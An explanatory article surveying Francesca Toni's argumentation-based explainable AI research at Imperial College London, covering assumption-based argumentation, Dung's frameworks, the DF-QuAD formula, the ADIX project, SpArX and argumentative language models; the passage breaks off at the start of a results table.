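# Francesca Toni's research programme in argumentation-based explainable AI at Imperial College London

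## From logic programming to computational argumentation

Francesca Toni is Professor in Computational Logic at Imperial College London, where she leads the Computational Logic and Argumentation group (CLArg). She mainly studies explainable AI (XAI), research on methods that show people why an AI system gave a particular output. Her approach uses computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents information as arguments and the relations between them, with formal rules for what to conclude. On her home page, Toni also lists a research chair from the Royal Academy of Engineering and JP Morgan, a European Research Council grant for a project called ADIX, and her role as founding leader of Imperial's Centre for eXplainable AI.

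Toni and her colleagues hold that a graph of arguments can give a faithful explanation, one that reflects how the system actually reached its output, whether or not it sounds convincing. Their reason is that a fixed formula computes the output from the graph and anyone can retrace the calculation. They also claim that such a system is contestable, meaning that people can challenge its outputs or reasoning on stated grounds and get them revised if the challenge succeeds. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, make both claims for ArgLLMs, a method in which a language model writes and scores arguments for and against a statement. They compare the argument graph to the rules of a decision tree, which themselves explain what the tree does.

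The formal machinery behind these claims is a good deal older than the interest in explanation. It came out of logic programming.

Toni took a degree in computing at the University of Pisa in 1990 and a PhD at Imperial in 1995, according to Imperial's notice for her inaugural lecture. Her supervisor was Robert Kowalski, one of the founders of logic programming, and her thesis was on abductive logic programming. A logic program is a list of rules of the form "this holds if these conditions hold", and the computer answers a question by looking for a chain of rules that leads to the answer. A condition can be negative, such as "not guilty", which the computer takes to be true when no chain of rules proves "guilty". This is called negation as failure. Abductive logic programming also lets the programmer mark positive statements that the computer may assume without proof, and add constraints that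 rule out unwanted assumptions.

Either way, the reasoner assumes something because nobody has shown the contrary, and the hard part is to say when that is reasonable. In 1991 Phan Minh Dung, of the Asian Institute of Technology in Bangkok, proposed a framework that unified several existing answers for logic programs. Kakas, Kowalski and Toni then pointed out that it amounted to a theory of argument, in which a set of assumptions is tenable if it can counter every attack on it. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), which became the founding paper of the field, Dung called this an "important insight" and a major source of inspiration for the work. Dung's theory also inspired Bondarenko, Toni and Kowalski's *An assumption-based framework* (1993), and by 1997 the three were writing with Dung.

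### Default reasoning and assumption-based argumentation

Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. This suits mathematics but not most other reasoning. Most people who are told that Joe is a bird conclude that Joe flies, then withdraw that conclusion when they learn that Joe is a penguin. This is default reasoning, in which a conclusion stands until there is reason to believe otherwise. By the 1990s, AI researchers had developed half a dozen rival logics for it, each with its own notation and account of which conclusions were legitimate.

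Bondarenko, Dung and colleagues (1997), in *An abstract, argumentation-theoretic approach to default reasoning*, showed that many of these logics were special cases of one scheme, now called assumption-based argumentation. The scheme starts with an ordinary monotonic logic, adds a set of sentences as assumptions, and gives each assumption a contrary, the sentence whose proof would defeat it. An argument is a chain of rules from some assumptions to a conclusion. One argument attacks another if its conclusion is the contrary of an assumption the other relies on.

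The bird example, as Toni (2014) sets it out in *A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation*, needs three rules and two facts:

- X flies if X is a bird and X is normal.
- X does not fly if X is a penguin.
- X is a bird if X is a penguin.
- Tweety is a penguin.
- Joe is a bird.

The assumptions are "Tweety is normal" and "Joe is normal", and the contrary of each is that the bird does not fly. For Joe, there is an argument from "Joe is normal" to "Joe flies", and no chain of rules leads to the contrary, so the conclusion stands. There is a matching argument for Tweety, but the penguin rule yields "Tweety does not fly", which attacks the assumption that Tweety is normal. This attacking argument rests only on facts and rules. Since only assumptions can be attacked in this system, nothing can attack it, and the conclusion is that Tweety does not fly. Adding the fact that Joe is also a penguin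 creates the same attack on Joe's normality, so the conclusion that Joe flies no longer holds. The conclusion changes without any rule being deleted or rewritten, and the attacking argument is the reason for the change.

Tweety is an easy case because only one side has an unanswerable argument. Bondarenko and colleagues were more concerned with cases in which proving the contrary of an assumption also requires assumptions. Their running example is the presumption of innocence. The defaults "a person is innocent if not proved guilty" and "a person is guilty if not proved innocent" defeat each other. A single rule can even undermine itself, as in "a person is innocent if not proved innocent".

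Bondarenko and colleagues found that the standard accounts of most of the older logics accepted a set of assumptions only if it did not attack itself and attacked every assumption it left out. They called such a set stable. The two opposed defaults produce two stable sets, one for each verdict, while the self-undermining rule produces none, so one bad rule leaves the whole theory without an acceptable reading. They thought stability "unnecessarily opinionated", since it requires a position on every question, whether or not the question matters. They proposed admissibility instead, which requires that a set not attack itself and that it counterattack everything that attacks it. The self-undermining rule then does no damage, because a reasoner can decline to assume anything about it.

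The unification covered default logic, logic programming, autoepistemic logic (a logic of reasoning about one's own beliefs) and some others, but only certain instances of circumscription, another rival system. The algorithms covered less than the theory did. According to Toni's tutorial, every algorithm then available worked only for "flat" frameworks, in which no assumption can follow from other assumptions. These include logic programming and default logic, but not autoepistemic logic.

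The algorithms matter for the later work on explanation because they run as a dispute between two fictional players. A proponent builds an argument for the sentence in question, an opponent looks for attacks on it, the proponent must answer each attack, and so on until one side has nothing left to add. If the proponent succeeds, the procedure returns the assumptions used in defence and the opposing assumptions that the proponent chose to attack. A 2013 version by Toni also returns the whole tree of arguments and counterarguments. Such a record is already close to an explanation. In the handbook chapter *Assumption-Based Argumentation*, Čyras, Fan and colleagues describe work that used such records to explain why a logic program does or does not yield a given answer, and why one decision is better than another.

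The formalism is still in use. *ABA Learning via ASP* (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, 2023) addresses how to learn such frameworks, so that a person does not have to write all the rules by hand.

### Dung's abstract frameworks

Unlike assumption-based argumentation, Dung's 1995 theory leaves out the internal structure of arguments. Dung defined an argumentation framework as a pair consisting of a set of arguments and a relation recording which argument attacks which. He offered this as a formal account of an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best".

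Dung defined when an argument is acceptable using only the attack relation. An argument A is acceptable relative to a set S if S attacks every attacker of A. A set is admissible if none of its members attack one another and each is acceptable relative to the set. These definitions give several ways to decide which arguments to accept. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. The grounded extension is more cautious. It is built by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks, adding those that they defend, and repeating until there are no more to add.

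The two can give different results, as in the textbook example called the Nixon diamond. One argument is that Nixon is a Quaker and therefore a pacifist, and the other is that he is a Republican and therefore not a pacifist. Each attacks the other, so there are two preferred extensions, one for each conclusion. The grounded extension is empty, so a sceptical reasoner accepts neither conclusion.

Dung showed that default logic, logic programming and one of the main philosophical theories of defeasible reasoning all fit this framework, as do solutions from the theory of n-person games. The lasting contribution was to separate building arguments from deciding which of them to accept. Assumption-based argumentation builds the arguments, and Dung's definitions can then be used to decide which are acceptable. Other researchers put entirely different content in the nodes. By the time of a retrospective,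 *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning: 25 years later*, Google Scholar showed more than 4,000 citations of Dung's paper. The retrospective also lists extensions such as support between arguments, weights and probabilities.

### From acceptance to strength

Those last extensions address a limitation of Dung's frameworks, in which an argument is either accepted or not and the only relation is attack. The outputs that people want explained are often matters of degree, such as a score, a confidence or a ranking of options. An explanation of why a system is 75 per cent confident in a statement has to show which considerations raised the figure, which lowered it, and by roughly how much. A set of accepted arguments does not contain this information.

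Toni's group first encountered the problem in engineering design. Designers had long used the Issue Based Information System, a notation from 1970, to diagram a question, its possible answers, and the points for and against each answer. In 2015 Toni and colleagues in Italy and in Imperial's engineering departments added numbers to these diagrams and used an algorithm, QuAD, to score the answers. One real case concerned how to control a room's ventilation. Central control by the building's management system would save energy. User control would please the occupants, but careless users could cause losses.

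This line of work produced a general structure called the quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF). Freedman and colleagues define a QBAF as a set of arguments, a relation of attack, a relation of support, and a function that gives each argument a base score from 0 to 1. The base score is the argument's strength before its attackers and supporters are taken into account. A second function, called a gradual semantics, computes the argument's final strength with them included.

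The gradual semantics that much of Toni's later work uses is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free QuAD", from Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*. It has two steps. The first combines the attackers of an argument into a single number, and does the same separately for its supporters. If the attackers have final strengths v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, their combined strength is

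vₐ = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ),

or 0 if there are none. The same formula applied to the supporters gives vₛ. The second step moves the base score v₀ in proportion to the difference:

- if vₐ is at least as large as vₛ, the final strength is v₀ − v₀ × (vₐ − vₛ);
- if vₛ is larger, the final strength is v₀ + (1 − v₀) × (vₛ − vₐ).

When attack outweighs support, an argument's score falls from its base score by a share of the distance to 0, and when support outweighs attack, it rises by a share of the distance to 1. An argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its base score, so the calculation for a tree of arguments starts at the outermost arguments and works inwards to the claim.

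Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.5, one supporter at 0.8 and one attacker at 0.6. Support exceeds attack by 0.2, and the distance from 0.5 to 1 is 0.5, so the final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If a second attacker at 0.5 is added, the attackers combine to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which equals the support, and the claim returns to its base score. A reader can therefore attribute the drop from 0.6 to 0.5 to the new argument.

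When an argument had both attackers and supporters, the older QuAD formula computed one value from the base score and the attackers, another from the base score and the supporters, and averaged the two. This could make scores jump. For example, with a base score of 0.5, a single attacker at full strength reduces an argument's score to 0. Adding a supporter with a strength of only 0.01 then raises the score to about 0.25 under QuAD, but to 0.005 under DF-QuAD. Rago and colleagues showed in slides for a 2016 talk that, in the ventilation case, adding the point about careless users cut the score of user control from 0.950 to 0.675 under QuAD and to 0.850 under DF-QuAD. These figures correspond to a base score of 0.5, a supporter at 0.9 and an attacker at only 0.2, so the drop under QuAD does look excessive.

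In their extended abstract, Rago and colleagues compared the two algorithms on engineering design and e-democracy and found that either could be the better choice, depending on the purpose. They also described using DF-QuAD in reverse, to tell a user which base score to change, or which argument to add, to get the ranking they expected. The slides include a warning that this is undesirable where manipulation could be a problem. This reverse use is an early form of the contestability that later became central to the programme. The risk of manipulation remains, because people can rig a result by changing the graph in the same ways they would to correct an error.

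When a framework has no supporters and every base score is 1, DF-QuAD matches Dung's cautious grounded semantics, at least for graphs without loops, which the original algorithm was designed for. It gives strength 1 to the arguments in the grounded extension and 0 to the rest, so Tweety's case comes out as before. In *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, Rago, Čyras and Toni extended the formula to graphs with loops by fixing all base scores at 0.5. They sketched a proof that a solution exists but could only conjecture that it is unique.

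Some features of the formula deserve more suspicion. It has no term for overlap, so it counts two wordings of the same reason as two reasons. It also saturates. One attacker at full strength brings the combined attack to 1, after which further attackers make no difference, and a single supporter at full strength cancels them all. Finally, a designer, a vote or another AI model has to supply the base scores, and the arithmetic, however transparent, cannot correct a badly chosen score.

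### CLArg and machine arguing

Toni returned to Imperial as a lecturer in 2000 and formed CLArg there in 2010. The group's stated aim was to advance the models, systems and applications of argumentation, in the broad sense used in AI. CLArg now divides its research into three themes. The first, computational argumentation, is the tradition described so far. The second, argument mining, is the automatic detection of arguments, their parts and the relations between them in text, which can produce a graph without a logician or an engineer drawing it. The third is explainable AI, which the group values for trust and for other uses, such as checking that a system is fair and extracting what it has learned.

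Explanation was not yet the main theme when Toni gave her inaugural lecture in 2016. The notice for the lecture begins by observing that people read conflicting reviews before they buy a book or a car, and expect doctors to weigh up different treatments. Toni proposed that if machines are to give useful advice, "we need to empower them to argue". To do that, they need a way to reason with general rules that have exceptions. Her examples were that birds fly and that people should walk rather than run during a fire alarm. She had in mind applications to medical decisions, legal judgements, engineering design and social networks.

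The notice applied the 1997 agenda to machines that give advice, but it did not include the word "explain". Two years later, in the 2018 slides *From data and rules to argumentation frameworks*, Toni gave three purposes for building machines that argue, which were to resolve conflicts, to reason with incomplete information, and to explain outcomes.

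## What the research chair, the ERC grant and the centre set out to do

By early 2022 Toni held two large awards for work on explanation and led a research centre devoted to it. All three were based on the idea that an explanation should be an exchange in which people can respond.

### The chair

The first award was a research chair from the Royal Academy of Engineering and the bank J.P. Morgan. The Academy's scheme pairs an academic with a company for five years to do research that the company can use. Imperial College London's *Current and past projects* dates Toni's chair from October 2020 to September 2025. The Academy did not say how much the chair was worth when it announced the award.

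The Royal Academy of Engineering's announcement, *Six top university engineers funded to collaborate with industry*, described existing explainable AI as static and "one-way", from machine to human. Toni was to deliver machines capable of "two-way explanatory dialogues", in which the machines would explain their recommendations and people would question the explanations and give feedback. Toni saw a particular need in finance, where clients and regulators often did not understand the products, which held back the use of AI. The Academy's *Professor Francesca Toni* adds that the machines were intended to help banks fight money laundering and help customers make better investments.

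An earlier film recommender from Toni's group suggests what such a dialogue might involve. Silverman gives the example of *Catch Me If You Can* in *Machines we can trust, learn from and collaborate with*. One argument supports the film because the user likes its director, and a second attacks that conclusion because she has rated other dramas poorly. The user can ask why the system recommended the film. If she replies that she doesn't care about directors, the system gives every director less weight from then on.

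### ADIX

ADIX, short for Argumentation-based Deep Interactive eXplanations, was the more theoretical project. It was due to run from October 2021 to September 2026. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, puts the EU's contribution at €2.5 million and the total cost at €1.25 more, so the grant covered practically everything. Imperial College London's *About the project* lists three aims:

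- Argumentative abstractions: researchers represent the inner workings of an AI model as arguments and the relations between them.
- Explanatory exchanges: a person and a machine use these arguments to question and answer each other over several steps.
- Argumentative wrappers: people's feedback goes into a layer around the model, which can then change its later outputs.

The word "deep" contrasts this work with other research. CORDIS's *A radical re-thinking of explainable AI* criticises most of the field for producing "shallow, static explanations". A shallow explanation relates the output only to the inputs. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that low income counted most against the application, or that another £5,000 a year would have changed the result. Either statement could be true and useful, but neither shows how the model used the income figure. A deep explanation is meant to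 show the intermediate steps as well.

The wrappers are the least familiar part of the plan. Suppose a model for reading X-rays has learned to rely on a label that one hospital prints on its films. A radiologist who sees this in the explanation could object, and the wrapper would reduce the label's influence on future readings without changing the model. Analysts could later use the wrapper as a guide to repairing the model itself. In CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers April 2023 to September 2024, the project sensibly justifies this caution on the grounds that users can be biased or mistaken too, and analysts may need to limit the effect of their feedback. Wrappers do complicate faithfulness, because once a wrapper alters the outputs, a faithful explanation has to describe the model and the wrapper together.

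By September 2024 the project had methods for the abstractions and a basic structure for the exchanges, but it was still working on the wrappers. It had also run a user study with explanations for QCancer, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. Other work used data on brain cancer patients, X-rays for pneumonia and osteoarthritis, contract law cases, reoffending and welfare benefits. This is a good range, but explaining a model trained on clinical data is still some way from helping a clinician with a patient. The project had not yet done the case studies meant to show all the parts working together in healthcare and law.

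Both awards have reached their planned end dates. CLArg's *Projects* lists the chair among past projects, and Imperial College London's *Professor Francesca Toni* no longer includes it among her titles. CLArg still listed ADIX as ongoing in May 2026, and Toni's profile listed her as affiliated with it in November, which may only mean that nobody had updated the page.

The Academy expected its chairs to leave behind a group that could support itself on outside grants, and some have been awarded. The European Research Council funded a follow-on project, CArLA, for 2025–2026. It applies methods from ADIX to causal discovery, which means working out from data what causes what. In 2026 Toni and colleagues at Cambridge and King's College London won £800,000 for a two-year project on AI agents that argue about decisions in chemical development. Ntumba reports in *Imperial researcher awarded Alchemy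 Frontier Funding to develop explainable AI* that it was one of three projects chosen from 50 applications.

### The centre

Imperial's Centre for eXplainable AI probably opened between June 2021 and March 2022. Toni's biography in Sapienza University of Rome's *Computational argumentation* (2021), written for a talk that June, mentions CLArg and two doctoral training centres but not the XAI centre. Her biography in Royal Holloway's *Explaining with argumentation* (2022), for a talk the following March, calls her the founder and leader of the engineering faculty's XAI research centre. These dates are only a rough guide because biographies often lag behind events.

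Imperial College London describes the centre as covering the full range of explanation methods, as well as psychology, human-computer interaction and applications in healthcare, finance and law. It places "a particular emphasis on interactive" exchanges between people and machines, including conversation, which are very close to the exchanges in ADIX and the dialogues promised for the chair. However, argumentation does not appear in the description. Toni's view of what an explanation should do seems to have shaped the centre's remit more than her view of how to build one.

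The centre's membership fits this reading. Imperial College London's *People* page lists a surgeon, a specialist in medical decision making, a professor of the mechanics of materials and several transport researchers. Six of the first twenty people in the alphabetical list, which runs as far as Toni, also signed CLArg's 2024 position paper on contestable AI. Toni is an investigator on three of the centre's seven listed projects. The other four include work on asthma care, cancer risk algorithms and drug-resistant bacteria.

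The seminars range even more widely. Imperial College London's *Explainable AI Seminars @ Imperial* lists nearly 100 talks since 2019, and only four have "argument" or a related word in the title. Counting by title slightly understates the number on argumentation, but talks on counterfactual explanations, which describe the changes to the input that would have changed the output, are far more common. The workshops listed in Imperial College London's *Events* are closer to Toni's interests. They include three on argumentation for explainable AI, a regular series on finance, and others on logic, energy and security.

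The centre's co-director, Francesco Leofante, works mainly on making counterfactual explanations robust, so that a small change to a model does not invalidate the advice already given. Under ADIX's definition, these explanations are shallow because they concern only inputs and outputs. Yet Leofante (2026) lists many publications with Toni on this subject. She evidently sees some value in shallow explanations, and has argued in talks that argumentation can support them too.

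Other researchers at Imperial have approached opaque AI differently. Alessio Lomuscio, who is not on the centre's list of members, leads a group that tries to verify neural networks mathematically before anyone deploys them. Lomuscio told Silverman that the aim was "mathematical proofs" that a safety-critical system will perform correctly in all scenarios. Such a proof can cover situations that nobody has tested, which an explanation of one decision cannot do. But somebody has to define "correctly" in advance, which is hard for a loan or a diagnosis. Stephen Muggleton favours systems that learn explicit logical rules, which people can then study to improve their own performance. Leofante and Lomuscio have combined verification with explanation, using formal methods to produce more robust explanations.

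### The case for argumentative explanations

Toni's case for using argumentation is spread across grant documents, talks and papers. The following version is a reconstruction, and neither the wording nor the division into five premises is hers:

1. People need explanations that they can question.
2. Most explainable AI offers only shallow, static explanations.
3. People explain things to one another by giving and answering reasons.
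4. Graphs of arguments can faithfully represent how an AI system reaches its outputs.
5. The same graphs let people object, and let the system revise its outputs in response.

The conclusion is that explainable AI should build on computational argumentation. The five premises support this fairly well as worded in the abstract of a 2024 talk, where Toni (2024) says that argumentation "can support" the interactive explanations that contestable AI requires. They do not support the stronger claim in the title of the group's position paper from the same year, *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, because they leave open whether some other method could also support such explanations. The first three premises concern what people need and what the field has given them, and the last two depend on technical results.

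#### Do people need explanations they can question?

In the slides for her talk *Interactive Explanations for Contestable AI*, Toni (2024) lists several ways an opaque system can go wrong. It may have learned to rely on an irrelevant feature of its training data, somebody may have manipulated its input, or it may be biased. Her example of manipulation is a stop sign that a vision system reads as a speed limit of 45. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) also point to guidelines and regulation that call for contestability.

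These are good reasons to let somebody question a system, but not necessarily the user. An auditor may want to probe a credit model for weeks, while a customer may only want to know how to get the loan. A doctor with ten minutes per patient may not want a discussion at all. What users want was still an open question at the centre's workshop in September 2022, where one speaker gave a short talk proposing a study of whether users care if AI explanations are robust. The premise is much more convincing for decisions with serious consequences than for films.

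#### Is most explainable AI shallow and static?

This was a broadly fair description of the field in 2020. Two of the most popular kinds of explanation were counterfactuals and feature attributions, which score each input by its influence on the output. Both were usually delivered all at once. In the abstract for another of her talks, CNR-IASI's *Argumentation-based Interactive Explanations* (2023), Toni calls such explanations "one shot" and says they are heavily represented in the literature. She contrasts them with "mechanistic" explanations, which reflect how the system works internally.

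But there were always exceptions, and some of them were presented at Imperial. The seminar series had talks in late 2019 on conversational explanations and on coaching machines through explanation, and one in 2021 on using explanations to debug language models. The charge of shallowness holds up less well today than the charge of being static, because many researchers now study the internal workings of neural networks directly. Recent seminars have covered causal abstraction, which relates a network's internal computation to a simpler causal model, and the mechanisms inside language models. Looking inside the model is therefore no longer enough to make Toni's programme unusual. Its plan to use one structure both to describe the inside of the model and to take in people's objections is still fairly distinctive.

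#### Do people explain by exchanging reasons?

The abstract in the Sant'Anna School's *Explainable AI via Computational Argumentation* says that the dialectical nature of argumentation "appears to match" some desirable features of explaining. Toni told Silverman that because people are used to arguing, it seems natural to base explainable AI on argument.

Toni cites evidence from the social sciences. In *Explaining in conversation*, Charles Antaki and Ivan Leudar (1992) found that people in ordinary talk often use explanations to support claims that others might dispute, as well as to report what caused an event. In *Explanation in artificial intelligence*, Tim Miller (2019) reviewed a large body of research from philosophy and psychology and concluded that explanation is social, a transfer of knowledge that works like a conversation. He also concluded that it is usually contrastive, meaning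 that people ask why one thing happened rather than another.

This supports interactive explanation, but two of Miller's other conclusions pose problems for Toni's methods. First, people select a few causes when they explain something, whereas a graph that faithfully represents a large model may contain hundreds of arguments. Somebody then has to decide what to leave out, and that choice can mislead. Second, probabilities and statistics persuade people less than causes do, yet the graphs in much of this work use numerical strengths. Telling a patient that an argument's strength fell from 0.6 to 0.5 may be accurate and still explain very little. People also explain things with examples, analogies and stories, which don't fit easily into links of attack and support. The evidence therefore favours letting people ask questions and raise objections, but there is less evidence on whether they should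 see a graph.

### Trust and recommendations

One objection to the goal of increasing trust is that a system can win trust without deserving it. When the ERC grant was announced, Toni said that transparency would "enable users to better trust AI", according to Brogan, in *€2.5m ERC Advanced grant to make AI more accessible*. The Academy went further, writing that explanations could engage people and "make them trust the methods' outputs". But a fluent justification could persuade a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis, leaving the patient worse off than if there had been no explanation.

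Toni's best reply is that she wants explanations to be faithful, and a faithful explanation of a bad decision should expose the bad reason. In the X-ray example, the radiologist would trust the model less after seeing that it relied on a hospital's label. This is a good answer, but it assumes that people notice bad reasons when they see them. Testing that assumption requires measuring whether an explanation makes people accept more of the correct outputs and fewer of the wrong ones. Asking them in a questionnaire how much they trust the system is not enough.

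Miller raised a different problem in 2023, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* Most decision-support tools give a recommendation and then explain it. Miller argued that this leaves people to accept or reject the machine's answer, and that many do so without thinking much about the explanation. Miller instead proposed "evaluative AI", which gives no recommendation. The person chooses which options to consider, and the machine supplies evidence for and against each. A doctor who suspects pneumonia would see what in the X-ray supports that diagnosis and what counts against it, and could then check other diagnoses the same way.

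Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that people given evidence for and against their hypotheses made more accurate decisions than people given a recommendation, but were slightly more likely to disregard the AI when it was right.

Argumentation looks well suited to Miller's proposal, since a graph of attacks and supports already holds evidence on both sides. The engineering tools that led to DF-QuAD already worked much like this, and a designer could hide the final scores. But this would depart from the original plans, which were for ADIX to explain outputs "by providing justifications in their support" and for the chair to develop machines that explain their recommendations. Both plans start from an answer the machine has already given, which is what Miller objects to. Miller presented his criticism at Toni's centre in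 a January 2024 seminar with much the same title as his proposal, and he, Toni and Leofante co-wrote a 2025 article with others on explainable AI in energy and critical infrastructure.

Miller's proposal also has a limit, which gives Toni a second reply. It suits a doctor or an engineer who has options and the authority to choose between them, but an applicant whom a bank's system has already turned down needs to know why and how to dispute the decision.

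## Whether argument graphs explain AI systems faithfully

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, without being faithful to how the model works, and the reverse is also possible. A bank's model might reject an applicant because of her postcode while the explanation she receives convincingly cites her income, and a true account of the model's workings might seem absurd to her. Robustness is a separate property, which means that an explanation stays valid when the input or the model changes slightly. A faithful explanation of an erratic model will be erratic too.

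Faithfulness is easier to define than to measure. Researchers usually test it by changing a model's input and observing the output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three such tests and shows that any two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model approves a loan for anyone with either a high income or large savings, and an applicant has both. An explanation that cites only her income passes a test of sufficiency, because her income alone would have got her the loan. It fails a test of comprehensiveness, because the model would still approve her without the income figure. Both tests are reasonable, so evaluators have to justify their choice between them for the setting.

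The paper covers only explanations that score or select inputs. Toni's programme aims for deep explanations, which give an evaluator more to check. The group has tried translating existing neural networks into graphs and has also built systems in which a graph computes the decision.

### Translating a neural network into a graph

The group's first method for neural networks treated neurons, or groups of them, as arguments. In Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues' *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (2020), one neuron can support another if its activation times the connecting weight is positive, and attack it if the product is negative. A graph of every neuron would be unreadable, so the designer chooses which ones to include. The strengths came from existing techniques, such as one that traces a prediction backwards through the network. Participants in an experiment found the explanations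 easier to understand, more insightful and better at inspiring trust than those from LIME and SHAP, which are popular feature-attribution methods. These are good results for plausibility, but the graph's faithfulness depended on which neurons the designer chose and which technique supplied the strengths.

Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2023), in *SpArX*, started from the observation that an explanation can match a network's inputs and outputs but misdescribe how it works. Their method applies to multi-layer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network in which each layer of neurons feeds the next. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results to a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed function to the total to get its activation.

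Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Gradual Argumentation Frameworks*, had shown that such a network already is a quantitative argumentation framework, given a suitable formula for the strengths. Each neuron is an argument. A positive weight is a support, a negative weight is an attack, and the bias fixes the base score. The final strength of each argument then equals the neuron's activation. This translation loses nothing, but it simplifies nothing either, and two hidden layers of 100 neurons have 10,000 links between them. SpArX therefore shrinks the network first:

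1. Run a dataset through the trained network and record the activation of every hidden neuron for every example.
2. Within each hidden layer, group the neurons whose activations are similar. A preset ratio determines how many groups remain.
3. Merge each group into a single neuron by combining the members' biases and weights. The input and output neurons stay as they were.
4. Translate the smaller network into a graph, in which each group is an argument and the sign of each combined weight makes it an attack or a support.

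The third step loses information. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, describe a version in which a merged neuron's outgoing weight is the sum of its members' weights. Suppose three neurons always have the same activation, say 0.8, and their weights to an output are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4. The merged neuron supports the output with a weight of 0.3. The output still receives a total of 0.24, but the graph contains one support and no attack, so a reader cannot tell from it that one of the three neurons counted against the output.

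SpArX measures how unfaithful the compressed network is to the original in two ways. Input-output unfaithfulness is the squared difference between the outputs of the two networks, summed over the dataset. Structural unfaithfulness is the squared difference between each hidden neuron's activation and that of its group. When the task is to explain a single decision, examples similar to that case get more weight. The structural measure is an advance on tests that compare only outputs, because it covers the hidden layers. But it is based on activations and leaves out the links between neurons, so in the three-neuron example both measures would be zero even though an attack has disappeared.

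Kim and Lee, of Gyeongsang National University in South Korea, applied both measures to networks trained on a breast cancer dataset with 569 cases. SpArX groups the neurons in every layer using activations from the original network, so errors build up from layer to layer. Kim and Lee instead compressed one layer, ran the data through the partly compressed network, and only then grouped the next layer. For a network with 20 hidden layers of 100 neurons, this cut the input-output error by about a fifth, from 0.0131 to 0.0104, but the structural error by only 6 per cent, from 0.4342 to 0.4084. These figures are useful for comparing the two methods, but there is no agreed threshold for deciding whether either is faithful enough.

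In *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks* (2025), Peacock, Mansi and colleagues in Toni's own group measured how much each argument and link influenced the output before and after compression, on four standard datasets. Compression preserved the influence of arguments fairly well. The rank correlation between the arguments' scores before and after compression stayed above 0.8 even with 90 per cent of the hidden neurons removed, and with moderate compression about 70 per cent of the ten most influential arguments stayed in the top ten.

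SpArX preserved the links much less well. Generally, only about 30 per cent of the ten most influential attacks and supports were still in the top ten after compression, and in most cases the single most influential link had dropped out. Heavier compression improved the figure on three of the datasets, probably because there were fewer links left to rank. The networks in this part of the study had at most 10 neurons per layer, so larger ones may behave differently. Still, the result matters because attacks and supports are what a graph adds to a ranked list of influences.

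An example in the same paper shows that a network's internal activations can change greatly under compression while its outputs barely change. The network classifies iris flowers, and for one flower a neuron in its second hidden layer is fully active, at 1.00. Peacock and colleagues compress each hidden layer to one neuron. All three outputs stay within 0.01 of their old values, but the only argument left in the second hidden layer has a strength of 0.0001. The high scores for two of the species must then come almost entirely from their base scores, so the graph barely explains them. This compression is extreme, presumably so that the graph would fit on the page, but it would have passed a test that compared only inputs and outputs.

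### Can people read hidden neurons as arguments?

Even a perfectly preserved graph would not show what its arguments mean. Each argument in the Tweety example had a conclusion that a person could accept or dispute, but a hidden neuron has only an activation. SpArX can label each group of neurons with a word cloud of the inputs that matter most to it, so a hidden argument in a cancer model might be labelled with several measurements of cell nuclei. A doctor could see which measurements go into the argument, but not what the combination stands for. A list of influential inputs is also close to what ADIX criticised as shallow, although here the doctor gets one list for each intermediate step.

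Depth makes the graph harder to read. Kim and Lee measure "cognitive complexity" by multiplying the numbers of groups in the hidden layers, which gives the number of routes through them. Two layers of 10 groups each have 100 routes, while 20 layers of two groups each have more than a million.

Kim and Lee also object to treating a bias as a base score, because a base score is supposed to be settled in advance, whereas a network starts training from random values. Training replaces those values with ones that fit the data, which weakens the objection. But training adjusts the biases and weights together, so a trained bias, unlike a base score set by an engineer, is not an independent judgement of an argument.

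"Attack" and "support" reasonably describe negative and positive weights. "Argument" is a looser description of a hidden neuron, and it fits best when people can recognise what the neuron responds to. For now, SpArX looks more useful to a developer checking a small model than to a patient or a loan applicant.

### Letting a graph compute the verdict

The arguments in an ArgLLM are at least sentences that anyone can read. Freedman and colleagues use two prompts to get a short argument for a claim and another against it from a language model. The model can decline if it finds no convincing argument. At depth 1, the graph contains the claim and these two arguments. Depth 2 adds a supporter and an attacker for each argument, making seven nodes in all. Freedman and colleagues then prompt the model to estimate how likely each argument is to be valid, from 0 to 100 per cent, and use the estimates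 as base scores. DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength, and the verdict is "true" if this is above 0.5.

The claim also needs a base score. It can be a neutral 0.5, or the model can estimate it in the same way as the others. With a neutral score at depth 1, the formula only compares the two arguments' scores, and the verdict is "true" if the supporter's score is higher than the attacker's and "false" otherwise.

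Freedman and colleagues tested seven models on three datasets of 500 claims, half of them true, so guessing would score about 0.50. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim needs several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. They ran an eighth, larger model, GPT-4o, on MedClaim only. They compared ArgLLMs with asking the model directly whether a claim was true, asking it for a confidence figure, and chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The table gives some of the accuracies, listing ArgLLM results at depth 1 and then depth 2.

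| Model and dataset | Direct question | Confidence figure | Chain-of-thought | ArgLLM, neutral base score | ArgLLM, estimated base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, TruthfulClaim | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72, 0.72 | 0.81, 0.78 |
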